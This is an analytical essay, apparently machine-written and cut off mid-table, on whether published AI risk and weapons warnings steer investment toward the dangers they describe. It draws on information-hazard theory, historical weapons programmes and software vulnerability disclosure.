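# Whether safety and governance writing steers investment toward the capabilities it warns about

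## What it means for a warning to steer investment

Researchers and officials who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write about abilities they fear, such as finding holes in software, helping someone build a weapon or manipulating people in large numbers. They publish so that others can prepare defences, test products or pass laws. Developers, investors, armed forces and criminals can read the same work, and one of them may take a description of a danger as advice about what to build. This worry is older than AI and also arises in software security. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) responds to the objection that a published threat model, the document recording what could go wrong with a product and what its designers did about it, is "a roadmap for attackers".

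Suppose a group of analysts ranks five dangerous AI capabilities in a report and puts automated hacking first. A year later, a defence ministry opens a programme in automated hacking, and a critic blames the report. The analysts reply that the ministry would have done it anyway, and that they ranked hacking first because several states were already working on it. The timing is consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, we would need to know what the officials read, what they had already planned, and what they would have done if the report had not been published.

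### Three kinds of document, four kinds of reader

A risk analysis gathers evidence on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives governments such an assessment, with guidance from more than 100 experts, but does not recommend any policy.

A threat taxonomy sorts dangers by type, with less emphasis on how likely they are. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to break out and keep itself running elsewhere).

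The remaining kind is a threshold or control list, in which regulators attach duties to a number or a named item. The United States keeps a Select Agent List of dangerous organisms and toxins, and its policies on dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm) cover certain experiments on some of them.

AI rules and risk reports rely on a few technical terms. A frontier AI model is one at or near the level of the most capable models in existence. A model learns from data during training, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something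 harmful, such as find and exploit software flaws. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish these from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully.

Four groups might act on such documents: founders and developers, investors, states, and non-state groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Developers often see the text early. For example, reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the consultation on the report by Bengio and colleagues.

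How much a reader gains from a warning depends on what the reader already knows and can do. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. They add that sophisticated adversaries probably know an easily found idea already or will soon find it, so publishing it gives them little, but unsophisticated adversaries may be unable to find it on their own. These points suggest that a warning is most likely to affect investment by readers who have the means to act but had missed the idea or underrated it. For AI capabilities, that description might fit a ministry new to the subject but rarely fits a leading AI company.

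### Bostrom's typology of information hazards

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes false alarms and propaganda. Bostrom separates the ways information travels, five of which matter here.

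| Hazard | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A general idea, even without details | The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb |
| Data | Specific details that help someone carry the idea out | The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon |
| Attention | Emphasis on an idea or fact already available | A defence debate fixed on one class of weapon, from which an enemy learns where to look |
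| Template | An example that others can copy | A firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor imitates |
| Signalling | What an act reveals about the person or body behind it | Able scholars avoid an important subject for fear of looking like cranks |

Attention hazard is the hazard most relevant to safety writing, because risk reports seldom reveal secrets. Bostrom argues that an adversary faces countless ways of doing harm and must find the few that would work well. Defenders who identify their own greatest weaknesses do part of that search for him, and the better they do it, the less he has left to search. So the fact that information was already public is an incomplete defence for repeating it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves the citations out of one paragraph, on the ground that each link to a public hazard makes dangerous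 detail a little easier to reach.

AI documents contain the same mixture. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, a forecast of what future models will be able to do could give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorised access to one (an attention hazard). Leaked details of the test methods could help the same actor draw the dangerous behaviour out of the model (a data hazard). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly cautions about sharing methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities.

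The typology shows how harm could happen but is not evidence that harm is common. Bostrom expressly leaves aside how frequent or serious these hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of information. He also thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Clumsy suppression can draw attention to an idea, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

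### How a text could move money, and what traces it would leave

Several steps separate reading a warning from spending money on the capability it describes, and the process can stop at any of them. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, trace the path from a new technique for faking audio or video to lasting harm. Someone must become aware of the technique, deploy it, and benefit enough to keep using it. Awareness can also require persuasion, since the person who notices a use for the technique may not control the budget. Their example is a scammer who sees the value of voice cloning but still has to convince a superior that it justifies the cost. Arguments from authoritative third parties help with that, and a safety report may provide them.

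Many capabilities never get past this stage. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

A text could steer investment through at least five channels. The simplest is that a reader learns of a capability they had not thought of and starts work on it. In that case, an investigator should find no meetings, hires or purchases on the subject before publication, and afterwards should find plans that cite the text or copy its odd phrasing and mistakes. An earlier file on the subject would almost rule out this channel.

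A reader who has known of an option for years may still pursue it after learning that a rival values or fears it. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme, which they say was prompted by American concern about bioterrorism. This kind of influence shows up in memos and intelligence assessments that discuss the rival's alarm more than the technology. But a rival may not believe the alarm. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing AI labs, each with private evidence of danger, which must decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Sharing the evidence fails to bring about joint action if the other lab suspects exaggeration. A competitor that sees a warning as a trick may leave its spending unchanged.

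Doubt about feasibility holds back many projects. An existence proof removes that doubt by showing that something can be done, without explaining how. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. The best evidence of this effect would be two documents, one shelving a project as impossible or too uncertain and a later one reviving it because of the demonstration. Speculation about a future danger cannot remove doubt about feasibility, but a published test result might, and in AI such results can serve as existence proofs.

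Thresholds and evaluations can also supply a measurable target, and funders like numbers they can check. Sociologists of technology describe a "promise-requirement cycle", in which a bold promise wins a field some years of support and the field's backers then demand a concrete result. A score on a dangerous-capability evaluation could serve as that result. If it did, the document's measure would appear in tenders, staff goals and product announcements, and effort would shift when the measure was revised.

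Finally, a warning can lend a technology prestige, because calling it dangerous implies that it is powerful, and some investors notice only the power. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, argues that gloomy stories about AI drew more public attention than cheerful ones, and that the resulting excitement attracted investment and pressed governments to write national AI strategies. The main example is a 2013 study in which two Oxford researchers, Osborne and Frey, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. About 200 reports on the future of work followed between 2013 and 2018, two-thirds of them in the last two years of that period.

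The number of reports is good evidence that the warning shifted attention, but much weaker evidence that it shifted money. Audétat also recounts that neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, had begun to give better results at about the same time. Investors could have responded to those results alone. To show that prestige attracted the money, one would want to find pitches and grant applications that rely on the warning, and funding for projects with the fashionable label but a weak technical plan.

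### The steering effect and its three sizes

A document might steer investment through any of the five channels. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without it. The steering effect is the change in an actor's investment that would not have happened, or would have happened later, if the document had not been published. AI risk assessors already make this kind of comparison for models. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which releasing a model adds risk beyond what existing models and other technologies pose.

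In symbols, let I₁(t) be what the actor has spent on the capability by time t, and I₀(t) what it would have spent by then without the document. The steering effect at that time is

S(t) = I₁(t) − I₀(t).

Investigators can observe how much was invested after a warning was published (I₁), at least when budgets are public, but they have to estimate how much would have been invested without it (I₀). They can base that estimate on earlier plans, on comparable actors who did not see the warning, or on how soon others reached the same idea without reading it.

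A document can affect investment to three degrees. The effect is largest when the programme would never have existed without the document, so I₀ stays at zero and the gap between I₁ and I₀ never closes. The effect is smaller when the document brings a programme forward by some number of years, so that a gap opens and then closes as I₀ catches up. Any harm then comes from the years gained, which may be trivial or may decide an arms race. In the smallest case, officials merely relabel existing work, so I₁ equals I₀ and there is no steering effect, even if a press release suggests one.

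A single budget can contain relabelled, accelerated and new spending. Suppose a ministry responds to a warning by announcing 100 million for automated hacking. Of this, 60 million is old research under a new heading, 30 million is money that officials had already scheduled for two years later, and 10 million is spending that nobody had planned. The warning's effect is 40 million at first, and 10 million once the two years have passed. A critic who quotes the announcement would put it at 100 million.

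Researchers relabel existing work often enough to distort any count of grants. After the United States launched its nanotechnology initiative in 2001, researchers in fields as different as chemistry, quantum physics and neurotechnology fought over what "nanotechnology" meant because, in Audétat's account, they all wanted a share of the money. A count of projects with "nano" in the title would have included much work that was going ahead anyway.

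The purpose of the money matters too. A ministry that reads about automated hacking may pay for better defences, as the analysts hoped. That spending should be counted separately from spending on hacking tools, though the two can be hard to tell apart because testing a defence may mean building the attack.

### Reverse causation

The most common mistake in judging these cases is to overlook reverse causation, where a document flags a capability because developers were already pursuing it. Good risk analysts make reverse causation more likely because they study laboratories, budgets and published research to forecast what is coming. The more accurate their forecast, the more closely later investment will match their warnings, even if no investor reads them.

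The 2023 taxonomy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a warning steered investment. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then building frontier models, helped write it. Customers and research teams would want some of the nine capabilities, such as long-horizon planning and skill at AI development, for ordinary reasons. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that developers can produce dangerous capabilities unintentionally, in which case there may be no separate investment decision for a document to influence.

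One of those authors was Jack Clark of Anthropic. Three years later, Clark and Marina Favaro published a paper arguing that AI systems were approaching recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds better AI, and calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, which reports on the paper, sets the warnings beside new model launches and filings to sell shares to the public. People close to the work may have seen where it was heading, and that knowledge may have shaped both the entry in the 2023 list and the systems of 2026. This reading is simpler than one in which the entry led to the systems.

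Warnings about AI and investment in it can rise together without either influencing the other, so the correlation alone does not establish whether warnings steer investment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), warnings about AI have circulated for a decade, during which companies embarked on the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The article attributes resistance to a slowdown partly to American labs' and policymakers' fear of losing the lead to China. A shared cause of this kind can drive both trends, as can a technical breakthrough that excites investors and alarms researchers at the same time.

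Spending that began before anyone outside the author's circle saw a warning cannot have started because of it, although the warning may have increased it. The publication date is often the wrong one to use for this comparison, because reviewers at companies and ministries may have read drafts months earlier.

People's later recollections are also weak evidence. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), a study of how people in biomedicine talk about the future, describes a tendency to revise past expectations to match what happened. A founder who says years later that an essay on AI risk inspired the company may be revising the past in this way, and so may an official who insists that a report changed nothing. A budget request written the month before publication is better evidence than either recollection.

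## Testing the claim on weapons programmes

Weapons programmes are useful test cases because investigators have since obtained messages, budgets and letters never meant for publication. Writers have traced four programmes partly to something their founders read or heard: al-Qaeda's attempt at biological weapons, Japan's germ-warfare units, the Soviet biological expansion of the early 1970s and the American atomic bomb. The evidence for these accounts ranges from a private message by one of the people in charge to a sentence that cites no source, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case.

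### Six questions

1. Did the actor read the document?
2. Did investment follow it?
3. Does the programme match what the document flagged?
4. What other sources pointed the same way?
5. What reason did insiders give at the time?
6. How much sooner did the programme start, and did it achieve anything?

A document cannot have steered a programme if nobody with influence over the programme read it or heard about it. A copy in an office or a citation in a memo is good evidence that officials read the document, but not that it influenced them. Officials collect far more than they act on, and someone who already favours a programme will gather texts that support it. The absence of a copy does not rule out the influence of a famous warning, because people also hear about such warnings through television and conversation, which leave no paper record.

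The order of events can be hard to establish, because the earliest budget investigators find is usually the earliest that survives, and interest in the weapon may have begun much sooner. A single event, such as an attack, may also have prompted both the warning and the funding. The initial funding is a poor guide to the final amount, since large programmes often begin with small grants.

A match on an oddity, such as a copied mistake, is much stronger evidence of influence than a match on the obvious option, which anyone who studied the subject would have chosen.

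The more sources there were for an idea, the less any one of them is likely to have mattered. But counting sources can mislead, because ten articles that repeat one speech are really one source, and an article may never have reached the people who made the decision.

The reasons insiders wrote down privately at the time are better evidence than those they wrote for the public. But people who propose a programme want money for it and will use whatever argument persuades the person holding the budget. Enemies' fear of a weapon is a good argument for funding it, even if the proposer became interested for some other reason.

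How much sooner a programme started because of a warning can only be estimated, since it depends on when the programme would have started otherwise. Whether the programme succeeded needs separate evidence, because one that began in response to a warning can still fail. The outcome can also easily bias judgements about the cause. If a programme killed thousands of people, the account of its origin seems more important, but the deaths are not evidence that the account is true.

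### Al-Qaeda and the message of April 1999

After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's Military Committee. The computers contained a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later known as Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how simply they could be made.

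Zawahiri had been reading Western publications. He told Atif that he had finished most of a book on the subject, and he attached a list of further reading from it, with journal articles and three more books. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) describes a larger collection of 11 books and 21 scientific papers from a training camp near Kandahar. Nearly all of it dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and half the books were too general to be of much practical use.

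Zawahiri was referring to public expressions of concern, however, not to these publications. In Bostrom's terms, the old books and papers were a possible data hazard and the public alarm was an attention hazard. Zawahiri does not say in the message whose alarm he meant. Leitenberg names William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who appeared on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Pita and Gunaratna say only that Cohen was "possibly" the source. They also mention an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. Confirming it would help settle the matter.

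At first sight, the timing fits the claim. According to Pita and Gunaratna, Atif and Zawahiri started their chemical and biological programme in May 1999, a month after the message, under a code name that means "yogurt". Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*, which draws on Cullison's account of the computers, shows that this was a proposed start-up sum. For scale, the same files include a complaint from Zawahiri to a subordinate about a $756 mobile phone bill, about a fifth of the higher figure.

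Al-Qaeda had wanted weapons of mass destruction for years by then. Harmouch (2025) reports in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, several hundred times what it set aside for "yogurt". When its leaders formalised the organisation in the early 1990s, they included a committee for such weapons, and in 1998 bin Laden declared that acquiring them was a religious duty. Public alarm about germs therefore did not create the ambition, although it may have extended it to biological weapons. But Leitenberg dates the start of al-Qaeda's biological efforts to 1997 or 1998, and if 1997 is right, they may have begun before Cohen's broadcast.

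Al-Qaeda's programme resembles the warnings only loosely. It settled on anthrax, the agent Cohen had talked about on television, but military programmes had studied anthrax for decades, and the group could have chosen it from the older literature alone. Leitenberg also thinks the early work aimed at a chemical weapon. The most specific resemblance is the belief that such weapons were easy to make. Officials kept repeating this, and it turned out to be wrong for al-Qaeda.

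There were other prompts. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoirs that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. News of a vast Soviet biological programme and a hidden Iraqi one had also come out between 1989 and 1995. Tenet's explanation is plausible, but he was an outsider writing in 2007, whereas Zawahiri, one of the two men who started the programme, gave his reason in a private message to the other a month before they began.

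Zawahiri's explanation is unusually good evidence because he had no public to impress and no past decision to defend. But he was recommending a programme to Atif, and may have mentioned the Americans' alarm partly because it would appeal to him. He also listed that alarm alongside the weapons' destructive power and the difficulty of defending against them.

The warnings probably led al-Qaeda to start its biological weapons work sooner. According to Zawahiri, the group had not thought of these weapons until Americans talked about them, even though the Tokyo attack had taken place four years earlier. But a group trying to buy uranium would very likely have considered biological weapons eventually. No one knows how many months or years the warnings saved.

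### What the message does not prove

The message shows what two leaders wanted in the spring of 1999, but not that they could make a weapon. Other files suggest that they were far from making one. Leitenberg reports that after several months Zawahiri dismissed the early work as "wasted effort and money".

Zawahiri had told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. Al-Qaeda recruited Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who made enquiries in Europe in 1999. He wrote back that he had failed to obtain a dangerous strain and needed more money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with a bachelor's degree, took over and worked near Kandahar for several months in 2001. The invasion forced him out that autumn, and Malaysian police arrested him in December.

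American officials gave conflicting accounts of how far the programme had got. In February 2002 General Tommy Franks, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that searches of more than 110 sites had found evidence that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons but none that it could make them. A year later Tenet told the Senate that bin Laden had "a sophisticated biological weapons capability". In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence concluded that the programme had been more advanced than analysts had believed and cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed agent. The commission admitted doubts about those reports, and one of its members later said they deserved as much scepticism as the earlier claims about Iraq's biological weapons.

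Harmouch takes the more alarming view that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. She adds that Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders his work was successful. Leitenberg's account is better supported because it relies on declassified letters in which al-Qaeda's own recruit describes his failures. Those admissions are more credible than Sufaat's report of success to his superiors.

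How much harm the warnings could have done depends on which account is right. If Leitenberg is right, they steered a few thousand dollars and a few people's time into a programme that failed. On Harmouch's account, they may have helped to start a programme that it took a war to stop.

### Does official alarm advertise bioterrorism?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) draws a much broader conclusion from Zawahiri's message, arguing that overheated American discussion specifically provoked al-Qaeda's efforts. He writes that if terrorists succeed with a biological weapon in the coming decades, much of the blame will belong to the people who kept explaining how useful it would be.

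Leitenberg's main complaint is that officials and experts exaggerated the threat. Between 1995 and 2001, they repeatedly said that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether. He objects that whether and when one happened depended partly on how they described the threat and who was listening. They also credited terrorists, who had yet to master basic microbiology, with abilities that only states had shown. A terrorist who believed these speeches would have thought the weapons far easier to make than they were.

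That complaint does not fit the idea of an information hazard well, because information hazards involve true information and Leitenberg's point is that much of what officials said was false. An adversary who believes a false claim that a weapon is easy to make may waste money on it, as Zawahiri thought had happened. The al-Qaeda case therefore provides little evidence about accurate warnings, though false ones could still be dangerous, since a more capable group might persist after the first failure.

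Leitenberg's own evidence also counts against a general advertising effect. American alarm grew enormously after September 2001, when someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists and killed five people. If alarm reliably attracted terrorists, more groups should have started programmes afterwards, but Leitenberg wrote in 2009 that there were no public signs of any other international terrorist group doing so, or of al-Qaeda resuming its work. Harmouch disputes this, citing several later plots involving poisons and publications from 2022 and 2023 in which senior al-Qaeda figures urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction. These figures justify the weapons mainly as retaliation and deterrence, a different motive from the one in Zawahiri's message.

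Officials spoke publicly because they wanted vaccines, better disease surveillance and secure laboratories, and governments rarely pay for protection against a danger that voters and legislators have never heard of. Leitenberg accepts that the "wake-up calls" were meant to reduce the consequences of an attack. In Powell's *Biological Risks*, an extract from the 2008 report of a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, the commissioners point out that most developing countries had largely ignored the security of dangerous pathogens because other needs competed for limited budgets. Such neglect is hard to fix without discussing the danger publicly.

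By 2009 the US government had authorised $57 billion for biological defence since the anthrax letters, according to Leitenberg. He thinks Vice President Dick Cheney drove the policy and was influenced partly by Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise simulating a fictional attack, which its designers intended to frighten policymakers. Alarm therefore probably steered money towards defence as well, although the letters themselves are an obvious rival explanation. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist from the US Army's biodefence laboratory as the sender.

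On these figures, the warnings moved far more money into defence than into al-Qaeda's programme. The comparison is less conclusive than it seems, because a cheap weapon that worked could do enormous damage, and Leitenberg thinks much of the defence money would have saved more lives if the government had spent it on ordinary diseases. The reply about public support justifies asking for money in public, but not telling the public that the weapon is easy to make, which is the part of the message that Zawahiri noticed.

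### Japan and the ban of 1925

A ban can also draw attention to a weapon. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review article from two universities in Ohio, the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty inspired Shiro Ishii, an army doctor and microbiologist who later founded Japan's biological weapons programme. Ishii reasoned that governments would not have prohibited these weapons unless they had significant potential.

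If the story is true, it is a clear example of a control list working as an advertisement, but the support for it is thin. The review gives no reference for the sentence about Ishii's inspiration, although it cites established historians of the programme, including Sheldon Harris, for the crimes that followed. It also does not quote the delegation's report or anything Ishii wrote at the time. The story is a plausible claim by specialists that still needs documentary evidence.

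The dates are consistent with the claim. *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*, a Los Angeles Times article about Harris's book on the programme, says that Ishii became convinced in the late 1920s that biological weapons would be cheap and effective. He set up his first research station in Manchuria in 1932, seven years after the treaty, and many other things could have influenced him in that time.

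Ishii had at least one other source. He also studied what other countries were doing and concluded that Japan would fall behind without its own programme. German agents had tried to infect enemy horses and livestock during the First World War. The treaty may have been more useful to Ishii as an argument than as a source of information. He was a relatively junior officer who had to convince his superiors, and he could tell them that the great powers had taken these weapons seriously enough to outlaw them.

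The treaty's wording did not prohibit his plan. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the treaty restricted the use of the weapons but left countries free to develop and stockpile them. Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970. The ban drew attention to the weapons without stopping anyone from working on them, which is probably the worst combination for a regulator worried about steering investment toward them.

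*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (The Trench, 2025) records that the treaty covered bacteriological weapons only because Poland insisted on adding them. Had Poland not done so, the Japanese delegation would have had no ban on bacteriological weapons to report. Ishii might still have taken an interest in the subject, since League of Nations experts had already finished a report in 1924 that covered future chemical and bacteriological threats.

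Some diplomats of the period believed that publicizing weapons research would protect people. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, proposed asking scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He argued that if every country shared the knowledge, the weapons would become impracticable and countries would be unlikely to use them. This argument depends on publication helping defenders at least as much as attackers. The League's Assembly took up his proposal, but governments kept their research secret, so nobody tested his idea.

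Other countries provide a rough comparison with Japan. Delegates from 44 states took part in the 1925 conference, so many governments received much the same information as Japan. Britain did not start a biological weapons research programme until 1936, when it was responding to intelligence about Germany. The United States established its formal programme in 1943. If the ban by itself had strongly encouraged governments to develop these weapons, more of them should have started sooner.

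Japan differed in ways that had little to do with the treaty. In *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, the historian Sheldon Harris describes how ultranationalists increasingly controlled the officer corps, and how some of them assassinated politicians and seized Manchuria without orders from Tokyo. The occupation of Manchuria gave Ishii land, secrecy and prisoners. Two imperial decrees in 1936 gave the research units official status, and Harris estimates that annual spending on human biological warfare research was about $90 million in 1998 dollars.

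Ishii's main complex near Harbin had a staff of about 3,000, and an estimated 3,000 prisoners died there. Estimates of casualties from Japan's biological warfare across Asia range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. If the treaty brought Ishii's programme forward by even a year or two, the harm was very great. But the only evidence that it did is one unreferenced story about Ishii, whose army had other reasons to listen to him.

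### The Soviet expansion of the early 1970s

The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme in the 1920s, so no later document can have started it. But the leadership greatly enlarged the programme in the early 1970s, just as the country was signing the treaty that banned such weapons altogether, and that expansion needs explaining. The standard history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They relied heavily on interviews and memoirs because Russia has kept the main military files closed. Their account of the programme's organisation is therefore stronger than any account of its leaders' thinking.

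Western scientific literature supplied much of the content. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had followed the rise of molecular biology in Western journals. He persuaded the leadership that the new methods could produce new kinds of weapon and that Soviet science had fallen badly behind. In response, the leadership created a network of institutes under an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

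Ovchinnikov may have cared as much about biology as about weapons. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, and military money was the quickest way to rebuild it. If so, part of the new spending was overdue investment in ordinary science under a military label, much like the relabelled grants described earlier, and Ovchinnikov's own motive may have differed from the reason he gave the leadership.

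The journals he read published research results and few warnings. The best-known warning about genetic engineering appeared in July 1974, when a group of leading American biologists publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The Soviet leadership had already approved the expansion by then, so the biologists' appeal could not have caused Biopreparat.

Suspicion of the United States helps explain why Soviet leaders broke a treaty they had just signed. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile in 1970 and 1971. Former Soviet participants recall colleagues and superiors who assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme. Someone who believed that would have expected the treaty to restrain only the side that complied with it.

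American deception may have strengthened the belief. During the Cold War, US agencies used double agents to pass Soviet intelligence false reports about American weapons research. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that one such operation had suggested that the US had a secret biological programme. Feigning investment in a weapon is close to the opposite of a safety warning, but as in Zawahiri's message, one side could take the other's apparent interest as a reason for its own.

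Of these influences, the scientific literature most plausibly shaped what the programme did, since its new institutes worked on the methods that Ovchinnikov had read about. Distrust better explains the decision to break the treaty. The deception operations might have mattered, but Soviet leaders had many other reasons to distrust Washington, and no available record of their discussions shows that the false reports changed anyone's mind. The foreword to Leitenberg's 2005 monograph describes the expanded Soviet effort as the largest biological weapons programme the world had ever seen.

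### The Einstein-Szilard letter

In the clearest case of a warning leading to investment, the people who gave the warning wanted the investment. In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with help from colleagues, and Albert Einstein signed it. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. It cited signs of German interest, including a halt to uranium sales from mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. Szilard wanted to warn the government privately, and he was also urging physicists not to publish their results.

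Few warnings can be traced to a decision as directly as this one. The economist Alexander Sachs presented the letter to Roosevelt in person on 11 October 1939, and a new Advisory Committee on Uranium first met ten days later. Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had found the information important enough to convene a board to study it. Both letters survive, and *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, uses government files to reconstruct what followed.

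The match is equally close but less telling, because Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt asked for what Roosevelt then did. It recommended that he appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help to find money for experiments. When a document combines a warning with a request for funds, it is unsurprising that funding follows.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The letter does not account for all of the roughly $2 billion that the atomic bomb project eventually cost. The committee's first grant was $6,000, and the committee moved slowly for nearly two years. The project sped up in the second half of 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Their work grew out of a March 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had reached the idea of a practical bomb independently.

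The American government also had other ways to learn about the bomb. Enrico Fermi, who was working on fission with Szilard in New York, had briefed US Navy officials in March 1939, five months before the letter. Without Szilard's warning, Roosevelt would probably have learned about the bomb from the British by 1941 at the latest. The letter led to a committee and some early experience, and perhaps saved months, but it is much less likely that the bomb would never have existed without it.

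Szilard was mistaken about how far ahead the Germans might get. German scientists and army officials had begun organising uranium research in the spring of 1939, but they never came close to building a bomb. British officials likewise set up their biological programme after reports that Germany was developing germ weapons, but the German effort remained small and scattered. In both cases the warning led the side that feared a rival to build the weapon, while the supposed leader did comparatively little.

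### How the cases score

The table rates how strongly each answer supports the claim that the document or body of writing steered investment. The writing in question is American public warnings for al-Qaeda and Western scientific literature for the Soviet Union. A low score for other sources means that many existed. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a private statement of motive is stronger evidence than a loose resemblance, and achievement measures a programme's harm or success without showing who caused it.

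| Question | Al-Qaeda, 1999 | Japan, 1932 | Soviet expansion, early 1970s | Einstein-Szilard letter, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the actor read it? | Strong: Zawahiri mentions the warnings, though not whose they were | Moderate: a review says so without a reference | Strong: Ovchinnikov followed Western journals | Strong: Sachs presented it to Roosevelt |
| Did investment follow? | Moderate: a tiny budget, after years of interest in similar weapons | Moderate: first station seven years later | Moderate: a large increase in an old programme | Strong for the first $6,000, weaker for the later $2 billion |
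| Does the programme match? | Moderate: anthrax was an obvious choice | Moderate: the ban covered the whole class of weapons | Strong: new institutes used the new biology | Strong: Roosevelt did much of what the letter asked |
| Other sources? | Weak: the Tokyo attack, older books, news of state programmes | Weak: rival countries and wartime sabotage | Weak: suspicion of the United States, possibly fed by deception | Moderate: Fermi's briefing, then the British report |
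| Insiders' reason at the time? | Strong: a private message a month before the start | Weak: a later account of Ishii's argument | Weak: mostly memoirs and interviews | Strong: Roosevelt's written reply |
| How much sooner, and with what result? | Unknown; no confirmed weapon | Unknown; mass killing | Unknown; the largest programme of its kind | Perhaps months; a working bomb in 1945 |

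## What happens after software vulnerabilities are disclosed

Software security has much better data than the weapons cases, which are few and have gaps in their records. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, such as to read private files or take control of a computer. Researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities each year in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each one a number and a date. Security companies also record attacks on millions of machines. An investigator can therefore count the attacks on a flaw before and after publication, then compare them with attacks on flaws that are still secret. This gives an estimate of what would have happened without publication, a kind of estimate that historians of Ishii's programme never had.

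### From discovery to repair

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) describe the usual sequence in *Before We Knew It*. A programmer makes a mistake that testing misses, and someone finds it months or years later. A criminal or spy who finds it may write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it quietly against a few targets. An attack that happens before the public knows about the flaw is called a zero-day attack. Someone who means no harm reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is and writes a patch, which corrects the code.

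A software vulnerability is usually made public when its patch is released, and attackers then race to exploit it before users install the patch. They can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed, build an exploit from that, and use it for years on machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

Finders have long disagreed about how much to reveal and when. They have three main options.

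| Approach | Who learns of the flaw first | Argument for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone at once, even without a patch | Users can take precautions, and the vendor has to hurry | Attackers can strike before a patch exists |
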